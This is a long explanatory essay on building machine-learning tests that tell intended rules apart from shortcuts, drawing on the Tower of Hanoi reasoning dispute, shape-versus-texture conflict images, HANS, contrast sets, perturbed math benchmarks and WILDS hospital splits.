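If a rival rule scored the same as the intended rule in the last column, the tester would know before running any model that the design had failed.

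The entries for the ordinary quiz are guesses, but the tester can check some of them with a *partial-input baseline*, a model that receives too little of the input to use the intended rule. Here it would get the question and the answers but not the film. Geirhos and colleagues recommend baselines that cannot use the intended features, and mention several that did surprisingly well. Some answered questions about a film without seeing it, some solved reasoning problems from single cue words, and some recognised objects from local details alone.

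Suppose the baseline scores 45% on the ordinary quiz and a model that sees the film scores 60%. Comparing the 60% only with a chance level of 20% would greatly exaggerate the film's importance. The baseline's score shows that the full model could answer the easier questions without using the film, but not that it does. Even if the baseline scored only 20%, the test could still allow other shortcuts. For example, a model could choose the answer that shares the most words with the dialogue, which a baseline without the film would not reveal.

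### Who decides what counts as a shortcut

The objection that the intended solution depends on who is judging looks more serious given research on *adversarial examples*. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace such errors to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the label very well but that people cannot understand and a small change can disrupt.

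Their evidence came from two experiments, which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarises. In one, they trained networks only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class it had been altered to produce. For example, a picture that looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". The networks still did well on ordinary new photographs, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the class. In the other, they removed the non-robust features from the training images, and the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural photographs.

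These patterns are real features of the data, even though people overlook them. Whether using them counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a network accurately sorts photographs from one source, the patterns are legitimate evidence and a held-out test is the right test. If the claim is that it recognises animals whenever a person could, a rule that fails after a change people can't see is a shortcut. In the X-ray study, the hospital did predict pneumonia. Using it was acceptable for ranking the pooled patients but not for finding signs of disease in the lungs.

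This answer allows for standards other than human judgement. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people. The tester needs to state only which changes leave the right answer the same, such as moving a cow to a beach. This doesn't require a complete definition of the intended rule, which nobody has for recognising a cow.

It does require a precise claim written down before the results arrive. Even then, a failure may have another cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. An adversarial bug causes a real failure, but that failure isn't evidence that the network relied on a pattern in the data.

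### Puzzles with no solution

In a 2025 dispute, the claim was as broad as "reasoning" and some test items had no answer. *Large reasoning models* are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple asked whether these models had learned to reason in a general way or to match patterns. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator.

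In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

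The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle and the model. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had most of their token limit left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

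Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the results mostly reflected flaws in the experiments' design. The most damaging objection was that the original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. A model that recognised this got zero, the same score as a model that broke the rules.

Lawsen credits most of the writing to the AI model Claude Opus and, according to the technology news site The Decoder, later called the comment a joke filled with errors. But the objection about River Crossing is correct. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that a boat for three can get at most five pairs across, while a boat for four can get any number across. A simple search would have caught the mistake. With six pairs, each of the 12 people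 and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, which a computer can check in moments.

Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper covers only up to five pairs. They maintain that the main finding still holds, because most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution has just 11 moves. That is a fair defence of the result for those models, but not of the scores at six pairs and above.

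### What the collapse measured

Lawsen also argued that the models stopped because the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, which fits within the token limit, while 13 disks would exceed it at 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the sizes above 12. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size. In a revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse happened well below the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. That would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not why the first wrong move with eight disks came early, around move 40 of 255.

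But a steep drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks the method. Suppose it knows the method and gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves a puzzle with n disks with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. For p = 0.99, that is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. The curve looks like a collapse, although the error rate per move never changes. This would also explain why supplying the method did not help, since the model would already have it.

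A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all of these results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it made only about four valid moves before an error. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the two puzzles differ in familiarity as well as difficulty.

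Lawsen then asked several models instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues object to such tests because programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and because they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves. The program shows that a model can produce a known method, which is a different ability.

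Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so the model didn't have to write a long answer, but it still failed at around eight disks. In solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier because one pair can use the four-seat boat to ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same simple pattern for 197 trips. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

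Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system gives each move to a separate model call and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If only two answers compete and the errors are independent, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

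With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 100 million, which gives a 99% chance of completing all the moves. This calculation requires errors to be independent across votes, because voting can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) supplied the solution method and found that errors were uniformly rare in the Tower of Hanoi but clustered on a few hard moves in the checkers puzzle.

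These experiments tested different claims, each of which needs its own task.

| Claim | Suitable task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model can produce a known method | Write a program for the Tower of Hanoi | Very high accuracy at 15 disks, in few trials (Lawsen) |
| A model can carry out a method unaided | List every move | Collapse from seven or eight disks in early 2025 models (Shojaee and colleagues) |
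| A model can plan under tight constraints | River Crossing with a boat for three and at most five pairs | Most trouble at four and five pairs (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) |
| A system of many model calls can carry out a method | One move per call, with voting | No errors at 20 disks (Meyerson and colleagues) |

Newer models get further but still have limits. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the items and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, but average success fell sharply at the higher levels. Utsho and colleagues interpret abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching, although their formula for success over many steps predicts such drops from a small, constant error rate at each step. Tools make a large difference. On a task that requires keeping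 track of a changing arrangement, Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found accuracies of 76% to 94% with tools and 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone.

Later results contradict the broadest reading of Apple's 2025 paper, that such models cannot reason about hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models went on to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. A model that can do this can still make mistakes in a long list of moves, as people do. In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, the AI critic Gary Marcus supported the Apple paper but granted that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

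A tester can avoid most of this trouble by running a solver on every item, checking that a full answer fits into the output budget, and making the instructions match the scoring. Lawsen noticed a mismatch in the block puzzle, where the prompt required the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any valid one. Solvers don't exist for photographs or stories, but testers can give those items to people instead, as the image benchmark LAION-C and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI did.

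### Choosing items because models fail them

The quickest way to meet the difficulty condition is to collect examples and keep those that current models get wrong. ImageNet-A, one of the benchmarks that Geirhos and colleagues recommend, consists of natural photographs that several leading models consistently misclassified. In *adversarial collection*, people write new examples to try to fool a model that they can test as they write.

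This kind of selection can distort a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each classify 90% of photographs correctly and make their mistakes independently. A tester who keeps only the photographs that A gets wrong will report 0% for A and 90% for B, although the two are equally accurate.

It also does not separate difficulty from distribution shift. The filter may well collect cows on beaches, which would expose a reliance on grass, but it also collects obscure and blurred photographs and, above all, mislabelled ones. Suppose 2% of the labels in a large collection are wrong and a model correctly recognises 90% of the images. It will be marked wrong on nearly all the mislabelled images and on about 10% of the others. Mislabelled images then make up roughly 17% of the filtered set, and a better model will be marked wrong on them too.

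Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, criticise the trend towards adversarially built OOD tests on similar grounds. They argue that such tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. They prefer larger, better-designed data sets with more reliable labels and more attention to social bias.

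*Adversarial NLI* (2019) defends the method. It studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators looked for examples that fooled the model but another person would classify correctly, and a verification step guarded against wrong labels. Training on the new examples produced the best results at the time on existing benchmarks, so the annotators had found weaknesses that mattered beyond their own test. This is a good argument for training on adversarial examples, but a test made of them is still biased against the model the annotators were trying to fool.

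A tester can keep most of the benefit by using a model's failures to choose what to test next. If the model misclassifies many photographs of cows on beaches, the tester can identify that property, collect new photographs that have it, and keep them all, whether or not any model classifies them correctly. The new set has a known shift and does not depend on one model's mistakes.

Difficulty is also poor evidence that a test is free of shortcuts, as the Winograd Schema Challenge showed. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a test of common sense. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. A rule that always picks the first noun is therefore right exactly half the time.

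For years the challenge easily met the condition of difficulty. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance, in 2018, scored 57.1% on 285 examples, and a language model reached 90.1% a year later. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019, after additional training on similar problems. Geirhos and colleagues write that when researchers examined the suspiciously good results, they found that the challenge offered more opportunities for shortcuts than its designers had envisaged.

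Pairing the sentences does not block every shortcut. One pair consists of "The knife went through the butter because it was so sharp" and the same sentence with "soft" in place of "sharp". A rule that picks whichever noun more often appears near the adjective gets both right without using any knowledge of how knives cut butter. The rule helps much less with trophies and suitcases, because "big" and "small" are not strongly associated with one noun over the other. A designer who had listed word association as a likely shortcut could have tested it on every pair and dropped the pairs it solved. Others proposed making models choose an explanation for each answer, but *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* warns that this would make good questions even harder to write.

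## Building a test that separates the intended rule from a shortcut

After listing the likely shortcuts, a tester needs items on which the shortcuts give a different answer from the intended rule. In the training data, a shortcut's cue appears with the right answer, as grass appears with cows. The tester can remove the cue, or randomise it so that it carries no information, as in the star-and-moon test. The most revealing option is a *conflict item*, in which the cue points to a wrong answer. If all the training cows stood on grass and all the camels on sand, a photograph of a camel on grass would be one.

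### The arithmetic of conflict items

Suppose a model follows the intended rule on a share p of the items and the shortcut on the rest. On items where the two rules give the same answer, the model scores 100%. On items where they conflict, it scores p, because only the intended rule gives the right answer. If the tester randomises the shortcut cue between two classes, the rules agree on half the items and the model scores (1 + p)/2.

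| Share p on the intended rule | Cues agree | Cue randomised | Cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A model that always takes the shortcut looks like a guesser in the middle column, but not on conflict items.

Real models also guess. Suppose a model follows the intended rule on a share p of the items, follows the shortcut on a share s, and guesses among k answers on the remaining share g. It scores p + s + g/k on items where the cues agree and p + g/k on items where they conflict. The difference is s, however much the model guesses. A model that scores 90% when the cues agree and 60% when they conflict therefore took the shortcut on about 30% of the items. Testers should report the two scores separately, because the average of 75% would not show this.

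This calculation assumes that the model applies one rule to each item, and applies each rule at the same rate on both kinds of item. Neural networks usually weigh several cues at once, and which cue determines the answer depends on how strong each one is in that item. In that case, p depends on the designer's choice of items as well as on the model.

To build such a test, the designer

1. writes down, for every item, the answer that each rule would give,
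2. combines each value of the intended cue with each value of the shortcut cue equally often,
3. checks that people or models can recognise each cue on its own, and
4. counts three outcomes on the conflict items: the intended answer, the shortcut's answer and anything else.

### Shape against texture

The best-known conflict images come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used an image-processing method called style transfer to put textures from 48 pictures onto objects from 160 photographs with white backgrounds, producing images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the 1,280 images, 80 combined a shape and a texture from the same category, which left 1,200 conflict images.

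People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Among their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. For four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the figures were 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of random paintings had replaced the original textures, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training data as well as the network's design.

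These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue, and the researchers noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that this omission matters because a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape share, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let standard convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet labels, on average the networks named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%.

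### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the conflict images and the way people classified them. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

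Instead, they weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy the overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to destroy the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine surface detail but preserves most edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs under these conditions. The table gives accuracy in each condition as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs. CLIP is a network that learns to match images with captions.

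| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the pieces of each image were shuffled. A network that used only texture should lose little, because each piece keeps its surface pattern. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably.

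The two experiments are more compatible than their titles suggest. A network that can identify an animal from either its skin or its outline, but goes by the skin when they disagree, would choose the texture in every conflict image and lose no accuracy when the texture was removed. A conflict test measures which cue the model follows when the cues disagree, while a removal test measures how well it does without one of them. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applies this distinction to its own network, reporting a shift in preference towards shape without claiming that the network relies less on texture.

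Removal has its own weaknesses, most of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds straight edges between the pieces, which ordinary photographs do not have. Those edges may have caused part of the fall to 27.6%.

Kim and colleagues rebuilt the test with 6,000 images that each show either a clean shape or a clean texture. They scored shape and texture separately, giving a network more credit the higher it ranked the right label among all its labels. A standard ResNet-50 was almost neutral on these images. Its texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict images.

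The separate scores were most useful when the researchers degraded networks by storing their weights with fewer bits. On the old images, the shape preference rose as the networks got worse, but on the new ones, the scores for shape and texture both fell. This is good evidence against using the ratio alone. The evidence for the new images is weaker, because the researchers validated them partly by checking that various training methods had the effects they expected. The new images also don't put shape and texture in conflict, so they cannot show which cue a network would use if the two disagreed.

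### Conflict items for vision-language models

Most recent work uses models that take a text prompt along with the image. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these models on the texture–shape images. When the models chose from a list of categories, 53% to 74% of the answers that matched either cue matched the shape, a higher share than for the older networks but well below that for people. Changing the prompt moved the share between 49% and 72%. The training method also matters. In a small conflict test, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks mostly relied on texture and that language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

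*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to seven other conflicts, such as an object against a word written across it. Its design avoids several faults of older tests. For each conflict between two cues, it used every ordered pair of 16 categories, with seven images per pair (1,680 in all), so each category appeared equally often in each cue. The models' answers typically matched at least one of the cues in well over 90% of cases, so the count excluded few answers.

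People named the object instead of the written word 67.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemma-4-12B and 56.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. But when the researchers asked specifically for the word or for the object, the four models they report in detail complied at least 96% of the time. Prompts were much less effective for other cues. Asking Qwen3.5-9B to go by fine detail instead of coarse forms raised the share of answers based on fine detail only from 44.2% to 58.2%.

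The default question was "Which option best describes the image?" For a photograph of a dog with "car" written across it, that question has no single right answer. Preferring the word is a shortcut only when the instruction or the purpose of the system makes the object the intended cue. A test of this kind therefore needs a fixed prompt that specifies the intended cue, and its results apply to that prompt.

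### HANS and sentences that share words

Sentences make cleaner conflict items than images because a writer can keep the words and change only the grammar. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, had learned three faulty rules of thumb. They wrote a test called HANS to check for them.

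| Rule of thumb | What it assumes | Pair for which it fails | MNLI training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies anything made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
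| Constituent | A sentence implies every complete phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. The lexical overlap rule gives the right label for 2,158 of the 2,419 training pairs it applies to (89%). The 261 exceptions are about one in 1,500 of all training pairs. If they are equally rare in MNLI's held-out set of 9,815 pairs, that set contains about seven, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

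For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for pairs where the rule works and five for pairs where it fails. They filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, which gave 30,000 in total. Half the pairs for each rule have the label "entailment" (the second sentence follows), so a model that always gives this answer scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any arrangement, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence like "The book read the student" for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the models' training data.

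The study tested four models, including BERT, a Google language model that was among the best at the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the rules work, but their accuracy was below 10% in most cases where the rules fail. By the subtraction above, they took the shortcut on the great majority of pairs. BERT's accuracy reached 39% on one construction ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply "The actor saw the doctor") but was 0% when the test swapped subject and object.

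To check whether the conflict sentences were simply harder, the researchers tested 95 people from an online work platform. They averaged 76%, well below the 92% that people from the same platform had scored on MNLI, so they did find HANS difficult. But they showed no sign of using the shortcuts, scoring 75% where the rules work and 77% where they fail, while the models had a gap of around 90 points. Three linguists scored 97%, so the pairs do have clear right answers.

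### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) showed how little we can learn about a training method from one trained model. The study trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, all starting from the same pretrained BERT. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

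All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, and on those that swap subject and object, from 0% to 66%. They averaged 96% where the overlap rule gives the right answer and 28% where it gives the wrong one, so on average they gave the rule's answer on about 72% of the pairs where it is wrong.

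D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread in scores on blurred photographs among networks with equal held-out scores. HANS also shows which networks favour the intended rule over the shortcut, because its designers know which rule produces each answer. Where retraining is practical, testers should train several copies of a network and test each one.

Even the luckiest copy scored only 55% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. But most of the models did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built the same way to the training set. They then repeated this with some kinds of pair withheld. When BERT's extra training included only invalid conclusions from passive sentences, it scored 0% on valid ones. It had probably learned another shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

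### Contrast sets

HANS works because its designers guessed the shortcuts in advance. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that needs less foresight. Experts take an item from the ordinary test set and edit it as little as possible to change the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*.

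One of their items describes an astronaut whose career followed a normal path "once" NASA had picked her. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events and changes the correct answer. A rule that ignores this word gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one of them wrong. The main advantage over HANS is that the test can detect such a rule even if nobody has thought of it.

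To make a contrast set, a dataset's makers first list the phenomena the dataset is supposed to cover, such as the order of events. They then take items from the test set, edit them to vary those phenomena and label the results. Gardner and colleagues advise against running a model during the editing, because the edits would start to reflect that model's quirks. They made contrast sets for ten language datasets and found that about a week of one person's work was often enough for 1,000 items. Models were less accurate on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

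They also propose a stricter score, *consistency*, which counts a set only if the model gets every item in it right. For pairs with opposite answers, suppose a model ignores the edit on a share u of the pairs and gets both items right on the others. Its accuracy is then 1 − u/2 and its consistency 1 − u, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a consistency of 60%. If the errors were independent, consistency would be 0.8², or 64%. Consistency is lower than accuracy in both cases, so the two figures should not be compared directly. Larger contrast sets lower consistency further because the model has to get more items right for a set to count.

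Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near the test item, but the boundary could also be wrong there when the model passes, since the experts tried only a few of the possible edits.

### Rewritten mathematics problems

A language model may have seen published mathematics problems and their solutions in training, so it may answer them correctly from memory. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) as converting problems into templates with variable numbers and wording. A model should be unaffected by these changes if it knows the method, but will fail if it only remembers the published answer.

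A small drop on such a test can be due to chance. If a model has a steady 90% chance of solving each problem and is tested on 50 versions of a 100-problem set, its highest and lowest scores will typically differ by about 13 points by chance alone. Its score on the published set is subject to the same random variation. Comparing results on each original problem and its new version is more informative. If the model solves 12 problems only in the original form and 5 only in the new form, its score drops by 7 points, but a split at least this uneven happens about one time in seven when neither form is easier.

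New numbers can also make a problem harder, for example by turning two-digit sums into four-digit ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers also changes the mathematical constraints. For example, four children can share twelve sweets equally but not thirteen.

Which method looks robust depends on how the test problems are edited. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of prompting a model on GSM-Symbolic and found that having the model write a program to do the arithmetic was the least robust, although this method had originally excelled on problems with larger numbers. A likely reason is that current models can do school arithmetic without help, while a program based on a misreading of the problem will give a wrong answer even if it runs correctly.

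### Keeping or changing the method of solution

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem leaves the method of solution intact. A model that has learned to recognise a type of problem and apply the usual steps will pass a test built this way, even if it cannot tell when those steps are valid. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this weakness. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems, and edited each in two ways, one that kept the original method valid and one that made it invalid. Both edits were as small as possible and changed the final answer.

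| Model | Original problem | Edit keeps the method | Edit changes the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. The clearest case of memorised problems is MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Edits that kept the method lowered its accuracy from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the benchmark's public training set. On problems from the test set, its accuracy was 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after. For o1-mini, edits that kept the method made no difference, but edits that changed it lowered accuracy by 16 points, too large a drop to attribute to chance with 279 problems.

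The 16-point difference still does not measure how often o1-mini misapplied a familiar method, because the edited problems are also more difficult, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators often changed the required method by making the problem more complex, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial. The model's wrong answers are better evidence that it misapplied a familiar method.

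One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting next to each other. There are 120 groups of three, of which 10 are adjacent, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three give presentations in a set order, and each presenter must be sitting next to the one before. The middle person must now go second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

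This works as a conflict item because the old method and the right one give different answers, so a tester can count how often the old answer appears. Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors and attributed 8 of o1-mini's (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to such memorisation. The percentages are rough because the samples are small.

A designer can control for difficulty by writing new problems that need the changed method but do not resemble any published problem. If a model solves 80% of the new problems and 78% of the edited ones, difficulty explains nearly all of the drop. If it solves 95% of the new problems and 78% of the edited ones, the edited problems' resemblance to familiar ones is probably misleading it.

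*ReverseMath* (2026) states the original problem's answer and asks for one of the quantities the problem had given. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) rewrites problems in seven ways. Six of them, such as paraphrasing and adding typing errors, keep the answer the same. The seventh adds a contradictory premise, so the correct response is to report that no solution exists.

| Edit | What it can expose | Another possible reason for a drop |
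|---|---|---|
| Rephrase or rename | Dependence on familiar wording | The new wording is unclear |
| Change the numbers | A remembered answer | Harder arithmetic |
| Change a condition so that the old method fails | A familiar method applied blindly | A harder problem |
| Ask for a former given | Steps learned in one direction only | A harder calculation |
| Add a contradiction | A habit of always producing an answer | The prompt demands a number |

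*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* looks at problems that a model always solves in their original form. It calls the success robust if accuracy falls by no more than 10 points under each of seven kinds of edit, and spurious if it falls by 25 points or more under any of them. This rule is sensitive to chance because it depends on the worst of the seven results. With ten attempts at each kind of edit, a model with a 95% chance of success on every attempt would qualify as robust only about half the time.

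### Shortcuts that survive the edits

An edit can create a new cue while removing an old one. Of the 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model that keeps the overlap rule and adds an exception for negation would get full marks on a test made only of such pairs. HANS avoids this problem by using many constructions, most of them without negation.

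If editors always turn true statements into false ones, the edited sentences may share a slightly forced style, and a model can learn to label forced sentences false. Designers can prevent this by turning false statements into true ones equally often. If a classifier can still tell edited items from originals, the designers should check that the features that distinguish them do not predict the label.

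No set of edits covers every possible shortcut. Fully crossing ten two-valued cues takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each with enough items for a reliable score, and the designer still has to think of the ten cues. Gardner and colleagues do not expect even experts to find every gap in a dataset by intuition. Data from a hospital, website or camera not used in training can break links between cues and labels that the designer never listed, although this makes it harder to tell which broken link caused a failure.

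## Building a test by holding out sources or combinations

Fomin tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets that were left entirely out of training. Testers can hold out all the data from one hospital, camera or year in the same way. They can also hold out combinations of things that appear in the training data only separately.

### Splitting by hospital, camera or time

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the ten tests in *WILDS* with help from specialists who deal with such shifts in their work. For wildlife photographs, they randomly assigned each of 323 automatic cameras to training, tuning or testing, so a network is never tested on photographs from a camera it trained on. For satellite images, they trained on the years before 2013 and tested on 2016 and later.

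In the Camelyon17 test, a network has to decide whether the centre of a small square of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. The squares come from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and half of the squares show tumour. Three hospitals supplied the training data, a fourth supplied the data for tuning, and the fifth supplied the test data. The researchers chose the fifth hospital for testing because its slides looked the most distinctive. They trained the same network ten times with different random seeds.

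| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out squares from the three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| Fourth hospital (used for tuning) | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 |

Guessing would score 50%. Differences in how hospitals stain tissue are a likely cause of the drop, since earlier work had found them to be the main source of variation in similar data. But the held-out squares came from the same 30 slides as the training squares, so some of the drop may come from moving to new slides rather than to a new hospital.

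### Telling a shift from a harder test

The size of a drop depends on the difficulty of the new data as well as on the shift. Write A(P→Q) for the accuracy of a model trained on source P and tested on source Q. The usual comparison then splits into two parts:

A(P→P) − A(P→Q) = [A(P→P) − A(Q→Q)] + [A(Q→Q) − A(P→Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the sources, with each model tested on the source it was trained on. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, which is harder where farmers grow wheat more densely, even for a model trained on those fields. The second bracket is the performance lost by training on the wrong source.

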